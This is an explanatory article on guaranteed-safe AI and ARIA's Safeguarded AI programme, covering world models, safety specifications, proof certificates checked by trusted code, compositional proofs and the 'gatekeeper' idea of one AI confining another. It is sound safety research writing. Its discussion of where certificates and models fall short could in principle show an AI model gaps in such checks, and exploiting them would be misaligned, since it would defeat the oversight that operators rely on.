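# Shared scientific world models as a reusable base for guaranteed-safe AI

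## World models, safety specifications and what could be shared between deployments

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which a developer deploys an AI system only with a checkable, quantitative guarantee about its effects on the world. The guarantee depends on a mathematical model of the system's surroundings. If the world behaves in one of the ways the model allows, the probability of harm stays below a stated limit. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave this name to several separately developed research agendas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue first that evaluations and red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour, can find failures but cannot show that none remain. In other safety-critical industries, developers must state the assumptions from which they deduce an acceptable level of risk, so that a regulator can challenge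 them. The paper proposes the same requirement for developers of dangerous AI systems.

Much of the work in guaranteed-safe AI goes into the world model. Before anything can be proved, people have to describe how an electricity grid or a supply chain behaves, fit that description to data and have experts audit it. Few operators would bother if each had to start from nothing. An obvious way to save work is to build the modelling language and the scientific models once and have each deployment (one AI system, at one place, for one task) supply its own definition of harm and its own limit. Whether this would save work depends on how the parts of a guarantee relate to each other.

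### The three components

A guarantee of this kind needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

The world model describes the possible states of the surroundings and how they change, including in response to the AI system's actions. Dalrymple and colleagues define it formally as a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

The world model takes a current state from $S$ and an action from $A$, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and over what the AI system will observe. A single distribution could express only Bayesian uncertainty, where every possibility has a probability, such as a 30% chance that the wind drops in the next hour. Returning a set lets the modeller also express Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can defend a single probability, as with how a control-room engineer will react to an unfamiliar alarm. The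 modeller lists the reactions that might occur, without weighting them, and the verifier has to establish safety under each one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way, since a model of people that was both accurate and readable would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence.

They also ask for over-approximation where feasible, which means the model deliberately allows more than can really happen. A modeller who does not know how fast a power station can raise its output may allow every rate from zero to the maker's maximum. A proof that no permitted rate leads to a blackout then covers the true rate. The computed risk is higher as a result, because the bound has to hold for combinations that never occur.

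The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. It consists of a harm predicate, which defines the states or events that count as harm, and a risk threshold, which is the highest probability of harm allowed. The paper's formal definition already separates the two. A function $\psi$ takes the AI system's policy and the world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The system qualifies if the verifier finds that this number lies in a "permissible set", which the definition does not specify.

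Some properties can be specified without a world model. Adversarial robustness, the property that a small change to an input does not flip the output, involves only the AI system's inputs and outputs. Physical harm also depends on the environment. The same command to open a circuit breaker may be harmless on a quiet night but black out a town on a winter evening when a parallel line is down. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), therefore puts a model of the environment before any specification of physical safety.

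The verifier produces a certificate, which is evidence that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. Finding a certificate may be very hard, but an untrusted AI system can do the search. A simple trusted program can then check the certificate, which is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues mention proof checkers of a few hundred lines of human-written code.

Critics object that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also rests on assumptions about the world but leaves them unstated. They add that an AI system able to carry out dangerous long plans reliably would itself show that accurate models are possible. This last reply is weaker than it looks, because a predictive model buried in the weights of a neural network is no basis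 for a proof that people have to audit. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on AI agents that write software, points out that any formal specification of the world is itself another model. Extra detail can therefore narrow the gap to reality but never certify that it is closed, and a model that is adequate now may not remain so. The paper allows an exception where people have explicitly bounded both the part of the world in question and what they want from it. For a shared model, those bounds would have to come from validity conditions, which state the circumstances under which a user may rely on the model.

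### A specification taken apart

Dalrymple's thesis contains an example of a complete specification:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\Omega}\big(\exists v{:}V\;\; & \mathrm{Harmed}(v)(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{AIController})(\omega)) \\
\wedge\; \neg & \mathrm{Harmed}(v)(\mathrm{WorldModel}(S\mapsto\mathrm{DoNothing})(\omega))\big) < 10^{-4}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\omega$ stands for one complete set of values for the unknowns (the weather, the equipment faults and the demand). $S$ is now a slot in the world model for whatever is in control. The model runs twice on the same $\omega$, once with the AI controller in the slot and once with "do nothing". The expression in brackets is true if at least one person $v$ comes to harm in the AI run but not in the do-nothing run. Averaging over $\omega$ gives the probability of such an event, which must be below one in ten thousand.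 *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis for the programme from May 2026, keeps the comparison with doing nothing.

The formula is only an illustration, and a real deployment would have to specify details it leaves out. It gives no time period, and one in ten thousand per hour is a very different requirement from one in ten thousand per decade. It also doesn't define "do nothing". If that meant dispatching no power stations on a grid, nearly every baseline run would have a blackout, so almost no blackout would count against the AI controller and even a very bad controller would pass. The sensible baseline for a grid is the control scheme already in use.

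Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple asks that the bound hold for every initial condition $C$ in an infinite family $I$ of plausible ones. The members of $I$ have no weights, so the worst one determines the result.

The table sorts these parts by where one would expect them to belong. The labels are tentative and may not hold in practice.

| Part | On an electricity grid | Candidate for |
|---|---|---|
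| Modelling language | Notation for states, dynamics and uncertainty | Sharing |
| Dynamics inside WorldModel | How power flows and how generators respond | Sharing |
| Initial conditions ($I$) | Plant in service, stored energy, weather at the start | Local choice |
| Fitted parameters | Line ratings, demand curves, equipment failure rates | Local choice |
| Harm predicate (Harmed) | Blackout, injury, damaged equipment | Local choice |
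| Baseline (DoNothing) | The existing control scheme | Local choice |
| Risk threshold and period | $10^{-4}$ a year | Local choice |

"Local choice" covers both measuring quantities, such as line ratings, and deciding on a threshold. An operator can get the ratings wrong, but no measurement will show that the choice of threshold was mistaken.

According to the thesis, modellers can write the harm predicate in the same language as the dynamics, but the counterfactual comparison and the probability bound probably need an extended specification language. A harm predicate is therefore an expression over the model's variables and can refer only to what the model contains.

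The model and the values are also harder to separate than the table suggests. In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a general definition of harm, in which an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome whose utility is below a default level and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome. The default depends on context, and they store it inside the causal model with the utilities. Anyone who shared such a model would therefore be sharing a view of what people can normally expect as well as the physics. A team could keep these entries in a separate module, though people have long disputed whether scientists can keep a model free of value judgements at all.

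### Four claims about reuse

People who speak of sharing world models may have any of four claims in mind, in increasing order of strength:

1. The language is reusable. Teams in different fields write their models in one notation, with one defined meaning and one checker.
2. The domain model is reusable. Several deployments in one field start from the same dynamics and add their own parameters and initial conditions.
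3. The certificate is reusable. A proof about one AI system, once found, holds at other deployments too.
4. Everything except the threshold is reusable. Deployments differ only in the number on the right-hand side of the inequality.

The least demanding claim is that deployments can reuse the same language. Two teams can write in the same language and share no content, just as two Python programs can share no code. A common language still lets parties who distrust each other check one another's certificates. Dalrymple gives this as a reason for making ARIA's language and checker open source. Under the programme's plans, companies that build domain models with these tools may keep those models proprietary, so sharing the language does not require sharing the models.

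Most of the saved work would come from reusing domain models. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 (no model) to level 5 (no model is necessary because the specification holds in every possible world). Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. That audit is slow, skilled work, and ten operators sharing one model would need to do it only once. Some of this benefit would be lost if agents kept learning after deployment. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) envisages agents that keep refining a predictive model as they act, while building a symbolic abstraction of it for verification. Two sites with such agents would soon have different models, and a certificate for the original would cover neither until someone had checked the changes.

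A certificate is harder to reuse than a model because it concerns a particular AI system in a particular model. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems: a regulator or a second team needs good reason to believe that a proof pertains to the system in front of them and not to some other system. Much also depends on how general the proof is. The typical property in Dalrymple's thesis has the form

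$$\forall\theta\in\Theta,\;\; P\big(B(x(t_1(\theta)),\theta)\,\big|\,A(x(t_0(\theta)),\theta)\big)\in[l(\theta),u(\theta)].$$

This means that for every parameter value $\theta$ in $\Theta$, if condition $A$ is true of the state $x$ at time $t_0$, then the probability that $B$ is true at time $t_1$ is between $l(\theta)$ and $u(\theta)$. If $\theta$ includes the line ratings and failure rates that differ from site to site, an operator can insert local values to get bounds for their site. Similarly, a proof for all initial conditions in $I$ covers any site whose initial conditions are in $I$. Proofs about a single parameter setting and a single starting state are easier to find, but they are of little use at other sites.

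Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once satisfactory specifications and scalable verification exist, developers could verify each new AI system against those specifications at a much lower marginal cost. Their argument concerns a fixed specification and changing AI systems. Sharing between deployments requires a fixed world model, and perhaps a fixed AI system, with changing specifications, and the argument does not establish that costs would be low in that case.

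### An invented example: one grid model, several operators

Suppose, in a fictitious example with invented figures, that several operators share a model of transmission grids and an AI controller that dispatches power stations and batteries. Harm means a blackout caused by the AI controller, meaning one that would not have happened under the existing control scheme. For every initial condition in $I$ and every distribution that the model allows, the verifier proves that the yearly probability of such a blackout lies between $2\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$.

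A proved upper bound $u$ serves every threshold $\tau$ above it, because if $p\le u$ and $u<\tau$, then $p<\tau$. With a proved bound of $8\times10^{-5}$, operators with thresholds of $10^{-3}$, $10^{-4}$ and $9\times10^{-5}$ can all deploy without any new mathematics. In a revised text of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) also admits estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. An estimate of that kind does not give the same assurance, since it might still rise from $8\times10^{-5}$ past a threshold of $9\times10^{-5}$.

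An operator with a threshold of $5\times10^{-5}$ cannot deploy on this certificate, but the controller may still be safe enough for that site, because the threshold lies inside the interval. The interval may be wide because the shared model has to cover grids with older equipment or harsher winters. Fitting the model to local equipment and dropping initial conditions that cannot arise there removes possibilities, so the worst case can only fall or stay the same. The operator has to do this work to find out whether it falls far enough. The operator could also retrain the controller, but the old certificate would no longer apply, because it covered a different policy. For a threshold of $10^{-5}$, local fitting within the shared model cannot help, because the probability is at least $2\times10^{-5}$ under every possibility the model allows.

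Over-approximation is therefore a particular problem when operators share a model. The more kinds of site the model covers, the higher the bound tends to be for each of them. If an operator has a strict threshold, a controller that would pass with a purpose-built model may fail with the shared one.

The operator with the threshold of $10^{-4}$ has a margin of $2\times10^{-5}$ left for errors in the model itself. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a policy that provably meets its specification over $n$ steps will meet it in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. A year has 8,760 hourly steps, so $\epsilon$ has to stay below about $2.3\times10^{-9}$, or one relevant model error in 50,000 years. No operator has records that could directly support such a figure. If the model is shared, more users will find more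 mistakes, but a mistake that they all miss affects every site at once.

Suppose another operator, whose lines feed a hospital, keeps the threshold at $10^{-4}$ but counts brief voltage dips at the hospital as harm, because they can interrupt equipment. The shared model tracks the balance of supply and demand in five-minute steps, so it cannot represent a dip of a fifth of a second, and the operator cannot write the harm predicate in that model. The operator's engineers first have to add the local feeder, the protection relays, large motors starting nearby and the hospital's own backup supply, all on a timescale of milliseconds. They also need new measurements to fit these parts, experts to audit them, and a new proof.

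Even a predicate that needs no new variables can require a new certificate. Suppose an operator wants to count only blackouts longer than an hour. A plain bound on the probability of any blackout would cover these too, but the existing bound may not, because it counts only blackouts that the existing control scheme would have avoided. Suppose the AI controller causes a three-hour blackout in conditions where the existing scheme would have led to a ten-minute one. The shared predicate doesn't count this against the AI controller, because there is a blackout in both runs. The narrower predicate does, because only the AI run has a blackout longer than an hour. The new probability may therefore be higher than the old one, so the operator needs a new proof, though not a new model.

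Making the threshold less strict requires only comparing it with the bound already proved, while making it stricter requires a tighter proof or a better controller. Changing the harm predicate usually requires at least a new proof, and may require a new model.

### How much detail is enough

The hospital's difficulty follows from how Dalrymple and colleagues describe world models. They write that a world model need not be complete, and that how much detail is adequate depends on the safety specification and the AI system's context of use. They also say that the appropriate specification depends on the domain and the context. These claims count against the stronger forms of sharing, because nobody can judge whether a domain model is detailed enough until someone has said what counts as harm. Under the sharing proposal, each deployment decides that for itself after the model exists.

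One response is to build a model detailed enough for the most demanding harm predicate that anyone is likely to use. All users must then work with that detail, including operators who care only about blackouts, although the paper notes that a more abstract model may be easier to verify, with some loss of accuracy. Modellers could instead publish a coarser model and list the harm predicates it supports among its validity conditions. This is honest and takes little effort, but the hospital's operator would still lack a model that supports its harm predicate.

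The remaining possibility is to let users add detail without discarding what is already there. This requires the coarse model to be what Dalrymple and colleagues call a sound abstraction of the detailed one, meaning that it allows, in its own terms, every behaviour of the detailed model. If the engineers can show that the shared grid model is a sound abstraction of their millisecond model, with the same controller and baseline in both, the certificate for blackouts remains valid and only the proof about voltage dips is new. If a relay in the detailed model can trip a line in a way that the shared model excludes, the old certificate no longer covers their site. ARIA is trying to make such additions routine through a common framework for many modelling languages rather than one large model of everything.

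## ARIA's modelling language: a common framework instead of a single model

ARIA's tooling work covers a language for world models, specifications and certificates, software that stores them and checks the proofs, and interfaces that let domain experts correct an AI system's drafts.

According to ARIA's page on the tooling, the theory teams have to define both a syntax and a formal semantics for the language. The syntax is a set of rules for building large expressions out of small ones, in a form that software can store and track across versions. The semantics gives every expression a single mathematical meaning. Without it, two checkers could interpret the same model differently and disagree about whether a proof is valid.

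Neither of these contains a model of an electricity grid. ARIA is building the tools for writing such models and leaving others to write them.

### Why ARIA did not choose a fixed ontology

In computing, an ontology is a list of the kinds of things in the world and the ways they can be related. For a power grid, it might contain generators, lines and loads, and relations such as "supplies" and "protects". A fixed ontology would help people share models, because two teams that both wrote "line" would mean the same thing.

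Dalrymple nevertheless rejects a single model, citing *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that general methods that made better use of growing computing power have repeatedly outperformed programs into which AI researchers built their own knowledge of a subject. He concludes that the world's complexity is endless, and that researchers should build in only the methods for finding and capturing it. Dalrymple takes this to mean that people cannot fix the modelling language's contents in advance. As far as possible, he wants a meta-ontology, a framework in which many modelling languages can be defined and combined without the framework listing what exists. Ordinary differential equations are one of his examples. Their theory doesn't include generators, so an engineer who needs to model one writes down its equation.

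Sutton's essay supports only part of this. In his examples, such as chess, Go and speech recognition, programs compete on performance, and nobody has to read what the winner has learned. A world model for guaranteed-safe AI has to pass a human audit, and the auditors need the kind of readable structure that Sutton advises researchers to stop building in. Dalrymple's plan keeps that structure, with AI "copilots" drafting the models under the supervision of human experts. Ammann gives a simpler reason that doesn't depend on Sutton. Real systems mix discrete control with continuous physics and random surroundings, so committing to any one existing modelling language would rule out applications from the start.

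A meta-ontology leaves modellers to reconcile their own categories. Dalrymple's other example is the Semantic Web, a framework for publishing data in which every publisher can define its own categories and relations. Two hospitals can follow its standards and still need someone to work out which of their categories correspond before they can combine their records. Grid operators would have the same problem if one used "outage" for a line out of service and another used it for customers without power. A meta-ontology therefore makes the language reusable, but reusing domain models also requires an agreed vocabulary in each field, which somebody has to negotiate and maintain.

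### What the language has to express

Dalrymple's first thesis contains an initial list of modelling languages to unify, which fall into five families.

| Family | What it describes | Example on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| Differential equations | Quantities that change continuously | Frequency falling after a power station trips |
| Markov processes | Random moves between states, where only the present state affects what comes next | Equipment failing and returning to service |
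| Hybrid systems | Continuous change interrupted by sudden switches | A relay that opens when the current passes a limit |
| Petri nets | Tokens that move through a network, for processes that run side by side and compete for resources | Repair crews shared between several faults |
| Probabilistic models and programs | Random quantities and how they depend on each other | Demand, given tomorrow's weather |

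The last family includes large language models, because a language model draws each word or word fragment from a probability distribution. Neural networks in general pose no theoretical difficulty because they are continuous functions. But they are very large, so Ammann wants the modelling language to expose their internal arrays of numbers, so that storage and proof algorithms can use that structure.

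Translating between every pair of the five families would take ten translations. A common language reduces this to five, one for each family, and the saving grows as people add more families. The common language must be able to express everything the original languages can, so the programme sets very loose limits on what a model may contain.

A model can have infinitely many states, and a single state may take infinitely many numbers to describe. Dalrymple requires only that the state space be σ-compact, meaning that it is a union of countably many compact sets. Roughly, a set is compact if finitely many small regions can cover it, however small the regions have to be. This is useful in proofs, because a checker can sometimes handle infinitely many states by checking finitely many regions. The number line is not compact, but it is σ-compact, because the intervals from $-1$ to $1$, from $-2$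 to $2$ and so on together cover it.

The temperature along a power cable is a harder case because a full description gives a temperature at each of infinitely many points. But for each $n$, the temperature profiles whose values and slopes never exceed $n$ in absolute value form a compact set. Together these sets contain every profile with bounded values and slopes, so a model of the cable can meet the requirement.

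The language is to express Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty together using sets of probability distributions, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of a world model. It also needs rules for chaining uncertain steps together. The probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one, with the shortfall covering cases where the model returns no answer. According to Dalrymple, two lines of research, one motivated by AI safety, had independently arrived at almost the same structure.

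In this structure, the order of two steps can matter even when neither refers to the other, which participants at the programme's first workshop in December 2023 listed as a problem. Suppose a storm brings down line A or line B with equal probability, and an engineer sends the hospital's supply over one of the two. Nobody can assign probabilities to the engineer's choice. If the storm comes first in the model, the choice may depend on which line is down. In the worst case, the engineer always picks the dead line and the hospital loses its supply with probability 1. If the choice comes first, the probability is one half, whichever line the engineer picks. Teams that join their models therefore have to agree on what each unknown may depend on, as well as which quantities pass between the models. Otherwise, the combined model may give a bound that neither team intended.

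### Joining two models and their proofs

Much of ARIA's hope for reuse depends on composing models into larger ones. Each model has an open interface, which consists of the inputs it accepts and the outputs it exposes. Modellers connect these interfaces by stated rules and derive properties of the whole from properties already proved about the parts.

The usual technique for deriving such properties is assume-guarantee reasoning, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1985. Few components behave safely in every environment, so a component's supplier states an assumption about the inputs and proves a guarantee about the outputs that holds whenever the assumption is true. Capucci and Myers, who both hold ARIA grants, give a general mathematical account of the technique in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026).

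They start from Moore machines, which are among the simplest models with an interface. A Moore machine has a state $s$, an update rule $u$ that takes the state and an input $i$ to the next state, and a view $v$ that determines the visible output from the state. Let $\varphi$ be the condition that the state is safe, $\alpha$ the assumption about inputs and $\gamma$ the guarantee about outputs. The machine is certified if two implications hold:

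$$\varphi(s)\wedge\alpha(i)\Rightarrow\varphi(u(s,i)),\qquad \varphi(s)\Rightarrow\gamma(v(s)).$$

The first means that a safe state and an acceptable input always lead to another safe state. The second means that a safe state always produces an output that meets the guarantee. If the machine starts in a safe state and the inputs stay acceptable, it remains safe.

A small invented example has two parts, a substation and the feeder that runs from it to the hospital. The substation's state $x$ is the deviation of its voltage from normal, in percent. At each step, the new deviation is half the old one plus half of a disturbance $i$ from the rest of the network. The feeder's deviation $y$ follows the same rule, with the substation's output as its input.

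1. The substation's supplier assumes that disturbances never exceed 4% and defines a safe state as a deviation of at most 4%. Half of 4 plus half of 4 is 4, so a safe state leads to a safe state. The guarantee is an output within 4%.
2. The hospital's engineers assume that the feeder's input stays within 5% and prove in the same way that the feeder's deviation stays within 5%.
3. To join the two, somebody checks that the substation's guarantee implies the feeder's assumption. It does, because a voltage within 4% of normal is also within 5%.
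4. The joined system now has a contract of its own. If disturbances from the network stay within 4%, and both parts start in safe states, the voltage at the hospital stays within 5%.

The engineers did not need to know how the substation works. If the supplier later replaces its model with one that guarantees 4.5%, the proof about the feeder still holds and only the third step needs repeating. If the new model guaranteed 6%, the third step would fail, and somebody would have to improve one of the two contracts.

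Using contracts is convenient but makes the bounds less accurate. Analysing the two parts together shows that if the feeder starts within 4%, it stays within 4%. The contracts guarantee only 5%, because the feeder's proof has to cover any supplier whose output stays within 5%. Over-approximation loosens bounds for the same reason.

Capucci and Myers prove the general form of the joining rule, which lets any number of components be connected according to a wiring diagram. The diagram also needs a certificate, which has two conditions. The components' guarantees, together with the assumption about the outside world, must imply every component's assumption, and the components' guarantees must imply the guarantee for the whole. If both conditions hold and each component has its certificate, the assembled system has one too. The proof is short because machines and wiring diagrams are both lenses,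 mathematical objects consisting of one map that carries observations outwards and another that carries inputs inwards.

The rule also covers loops, such as when the hospital's large motors disturb the substation that supplies them. Each component can rely on the other's guarantee without circular reasoning because a Moore machine's output depends only on its present state. If both components are in safe states, their outputs are acceptable, so both will be in safe states at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to every step after that.

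A second rule covers models at different levels of detail, which was the question the hospital's case left open. If a map takes each state of a detailed model to a state of a coarse one and matches their dynamics exactly, a certificate for the coarse model gives a certificate for the detailed one. The published rule does not cover sound abstractions, which are coarse models that may allow behaviour the detailed model lacks. Simple safety conditions still carry over from these, because every move of the detailed model corresponds to a move that the coarse proof has covered.

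Mismatched timescales are another obstacle to using these rules on the hospital's original problem. The machines in the paper run in step with each other, but the shared grid model moved in five-minute steps and the feeder model in milliseconds. Before joining the two models, the engineers would have to build a version of the grid model on the shorter timescale, or work out what the coarse model implies about the voltage within each five-minute step.

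### Stability, and the allowance that joining uses up

Yes-or-no contracts suit some properties of physical systems better than others. Engineers often want to know whether a system returns to rest after a disturbance, and how far it strays in the meantime. They can show this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that is zero at the resting point and positive elsewhere. If its value keeps falling, the system returns to rest, and engineers can establish this without solving the equations of motion.

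For systems with inputs, Capucci and Myers use the notion of input-to-state stability. Small disturbances then cause only small departures from rest, and the effect of the starting state dies away. To certify this for a system in state $x$ with input $a$, it is enough to find a function $\varphi$ whose rate of change satisfies

$$\frac{d}{dt}\varphi(x)\le\alpha(a)-\kappa(\varphi(x)).$$

Here $\alpha$ measures the size of the disturbance, and $\kappa$ is an increasing function that describes how strongly the system pulls itself back.

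Suppose the substation and the feeder now change continuously, with $\dot x=-x+a$ and $\dot y=-y+\tfrac12x$. Taking $x^2$ and $y^2$ as the two Lyapunov functions, a few lines of algebra give

$$\frac{d}{dt}x^2\le a^2-x^2,\qquad \frac{d}{dt}y^2\le\tfrac14x^2-y^2.$$

The feeder sees the substation's deviation as a disturbance of size $\tfrac14x^2$. When the inequalities are added, the substation's own pull of $x^2$ absorbs that disturbance:

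$$\frac{d}{dt}(x^2+y^2)\le a^2-\tfrac34(x^2+y^2).$$

The joined system is stable, but its certificate now shows only three quarters of the original pull. Capucci and Myers call the missing quarter slack. They prove that certificates compose as long as the total slack leaves some pull at every size of deviation, and that slacks add up when systems are joined repeatedly. At a quarter per join, four joins would use up the allowance. For components in sequence, they reduce the check to a single inequality: some slack applied to the first component's guarantee has to be at least as large as the second component's assumption. (The printed example has the indices of the two components swapped.)

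A system can be stable even if the check fails. If the feeder doubled the substation's deviation instead of halving it, the required slack would be 4, far beyond the allowance, although the two parts in sequence would still settle. The engineers could repair the proof by replacing $y^2$ with $y^2/16$, which brings the slack back to a quarter. Teams that publish certificates independently may therefore find that the certificates need rescaling before they fit together. In a loop, however, a failed check can reflect real instability. If the feeder passed on the substation's full deviation and the substation received twice the feeder's deviation back, each part would be stable alone, but the pair would move further and further from rest, and no rescaling could produce a certificate.

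Such a certificate helps with reuse because it gives a bound without fixing what counts as harm. If disturbances stay within 4%, the last inequality implies that $x^2+y^2$ eventually falls to about 21.3 or below, so the voltage at the hospital settles within about 4.6% of normal. Once the start-up period is over, that is enough for an operator who counts anything over 5% as harm, but one with a limit of 3% needs a tighter proof. This is so even though the hospital's voltage in this example actually settles within 2%.

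The theorem has limits that matter for ARIA's larger aim. It covers only ordinary differential equations with finitely many variables, a known resting point and suitably smooth functions, and it gives no probability of harm. Capucci and Myers's general framework includes machines with random updates, but it treats the random steps of two machines running side by side as independent. If each of two lines has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000 under this assumption. If one storm causes both failures, the chance could be as high as 1 in 100. Modellers have to explicitly include the storm as a cause affecting both lines, and the joining rule has no check for this omission.

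Ordinary probability theory gives a cautious way to combine the risks, which is to add them. If the substation breaks its guarantee with probability at most $3\times10^{-5}$ a year, and the feeder fails with probability at most $4\times10^{-5}$ whenever its assumption holds, the total risk is at most $7\times10^{-5}$. This bound holds even if the failures are not independent, but it grows quickly in a system with thousands of parts. Capucci and Myers hope to extend their theory to supermartingales, which serve as Lyapunov functions for random systems and can give such probabilities. They leave this extension, and any practical implementation, to future work.

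Designing the contracts is also difficult. Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta (2020), in *Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, call it much harder than using a given set, especially where components depend on each other in a loop. Power grids are full of such loops. In a shared library, the supplier also has to choose a component's assumption before knowing who will use the component. If the assumption is too strict, few environments will meet it, and if it is too loose, the guarantee will be too weak to be useful.

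### Storing models that keep changing

A shared model will keep changing as operators correct errors, add equipment and refit parameters. AI agents may make such changes many times an hour. Ammann sets out the properties the storage system should have.

The system should store models as structured objects instead of text. Ordinary version control compares files line by line. It can report that two people edited the same line, but not that one of them changed a unit from kilowatts to megawatts and so affected an equation elsewhere. With structured models, the software can compare components, equations and types. The system should also keep abandoned branches so that later users can see what others tried.

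The system should accept a change only if the required proofs come with it. Ordinary databases already do something similar on a small scale, such as refusing an order that refers to a customer who does not exist. ARIA wants to extend this to theorems, so that checking a database constraint and checking a proof become the same operation. Everything in the store would then be correct relative to the proof checker and its axioms. The axioms include the world model, so the store could contain a wrong line rating and thousands of valid proofs that depend on it.

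Checking should also be incremental, so that adding a fact does not force the system to recheck the whole database. How much it must recheck depends on the kind of change. A new theorem about the grid does not affect the old theorems. A newly discovered relay fault may invalidate any safety proof that assumed the fault was absent, whereas a change that only removes possibilities leaves such proofs valid. The system therefore has to record which parts of a model each proof uses. Contracts reduce rechecking because a change inside one component does not affect the others as long as the component's guarantee still holds.

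Finally, every agent should work on its own copy and exchange changes later, so that thousands of them can search for proofs without waiting for each other. This can conflict with the rule about proofs. Suppose a power line can carry 100 MW and already carries 80. Two teams, working on separate copies, each connect a new 15 MW load and prove that the line can take it. Each change is valid by itself, but together they bring the line to 110 MW. The system therefore has to check again when it merges the copies, and Ammann asks that it identify the violated constraint instead of just displaying two conflicting texts.

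Ammann wants the store to keep certificates with the models they concern and, when a certificate fails, to return counterexamples that agents can use in their next search. For a grid controlled by a neural network, people may be unable to write a proof by hand, but they can train a second network to act as a Lyapunov function, which serves as the certificate, and check it with a small program.

### The comparison with relational databases

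Ammann writes that, in its most ambitious form, the language would resemble the relational model that Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and the SQL systems that grew out of it. Codd described data as tables with a precise mathematical meaning, separate from the way a machine stored them. Programmers could then request data without knowing how it was stored, and engineers could change the storage without breaking the programs.

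The comparison fits ARIA's plan in one important respect, which is that SQL lets its users define what their tables describe. A bank and a hospital define entirely different tables but use the same database software, so both benefit when someone makes it faster. Similarly, a common modelling language could let many fields share the work of building a good proof checker.

However, SQL has not given its users a shared vocabulary. After half a century of relational databases, companies that merge still have to work hard to reconcile their customer tables, because the software cannot determine whether both companies mean the same thing by "customer".

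ARIA also faces harder mathematics than Codd did. Codd's model needs only a few operations on finite tables, and a basic query always ends with an answer. But no algorithm can decide for every hybrid system whether it will reach a dangerous state. Having AI systems search for certificates helps only partly, because they are not guaranteed to find one. Some questions users ask in ARIA's language would therefore go unanswered, which is rare with SQL.

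Adoption was slow as well. The first official SQL standard came sixteen years after Codd's paper, and by then several companies were selling relational databases. ARIA expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of its language, and they may adopt a new notation faster than people did. Regulators and engineers still have to learn enough of it to audit what the agents write.

### How the programme changed

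ARIA published Dalrymple's first thesis in February 2024, and the £59m programme has been under way since the middle of that year. Besides funding the tooling, ARIA originally planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation that would train AI systems to build models and find proofs, and to fund teams that would try the results in areas such as energy and clinical trials. The programme was meant to produce a "gatekeeper", an AI system that lets another AI system act only within agreed limits.

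In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the £18m was meant to produce would soon appear anyway. He had already concluded that the selection would more likely than not end without a winner. ARIA moved the money, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to the tooling and expanded its scope from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and less formal kinds of knowledge.

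ARIA then dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The existing application projects, which built their own domain models, could run to their scheduled end. ARIA's programme page attributes the decision to developers making high-risk AI systems openly available, which the planners had thought might not happen. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it started, took over as director, and Dalrymple became technical adviser. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives a further reason: an early international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

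ARIA has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22m. Their targets include software that confines AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. The projects will test whether AI systems can make large formal proofs affordable, which matters for any use of the tooling, but they will provide less evidence about shared models of the physical world. A programming language can be defined exactly because people made it, whereas a model of a grid or an epidemic remains an approximation fitted to data. Ammann still plans to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027.

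### What existed by late 2026

The theory is the most visible part. In August 2026, ARIA's page listed 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed. It still described their intended joint output as a single document, about as long as a dissertation, defining the languages. Papers such as the one by Capucci and Myers supply pieces of it. At the 2023 workshop, participants had asked whether safety proofs for a whole system could be built from proofs about its components using the Grothendieck construction, a standard method in category theory for assembling a family of structures into one. Capucci and Myers answer part of this question by using a version of that construction for their stability result. In his wider list, Dalrymple also asked for a treatment of systems that combine random jumps, continuous change and partial differential equations, which their paper does not attempt.

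The software is further behind, or at least less public. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice of the funding call for the storage system and the interfaces, ARIA expected to fund three to six teams with £14.2m in total. Work on storage would last 27 months and work on interfaces 30, with a decision after the first twelve on whether to continue. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple promised an open-source release of the toolkit. A year later, according to ARIA's programme page, the programme was building and testing the toolkit, which would "mature" into usable infrastructure. The page announces no finished language, no public proof checker for it and no library of shared world models. Individual teams may have published their own code, but a grid operator could not yet write a model in ARIA's common language and have a second operator check a proof about it.

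CatColab is sometimes cited as an existing version of such a tool. Ammann's reading list describes it as a collaborative environment for formal, interoperable, conceptual modelling. It comes from the Topos Institute, a research organisation where Myers works, and Myers also leads one of ARIA's theory projects through Topos Research UK. But Ammann lists CatColab among works that motivate, ground or extend the programme's thinking, not among its products. CatColab makes shared editing of formal models more plausible, but it doesn't establish whether an operator could use it to certify an AI controller against a limit on probable harm, and nothing in Ammann's thesis suggests that anyone has done so.

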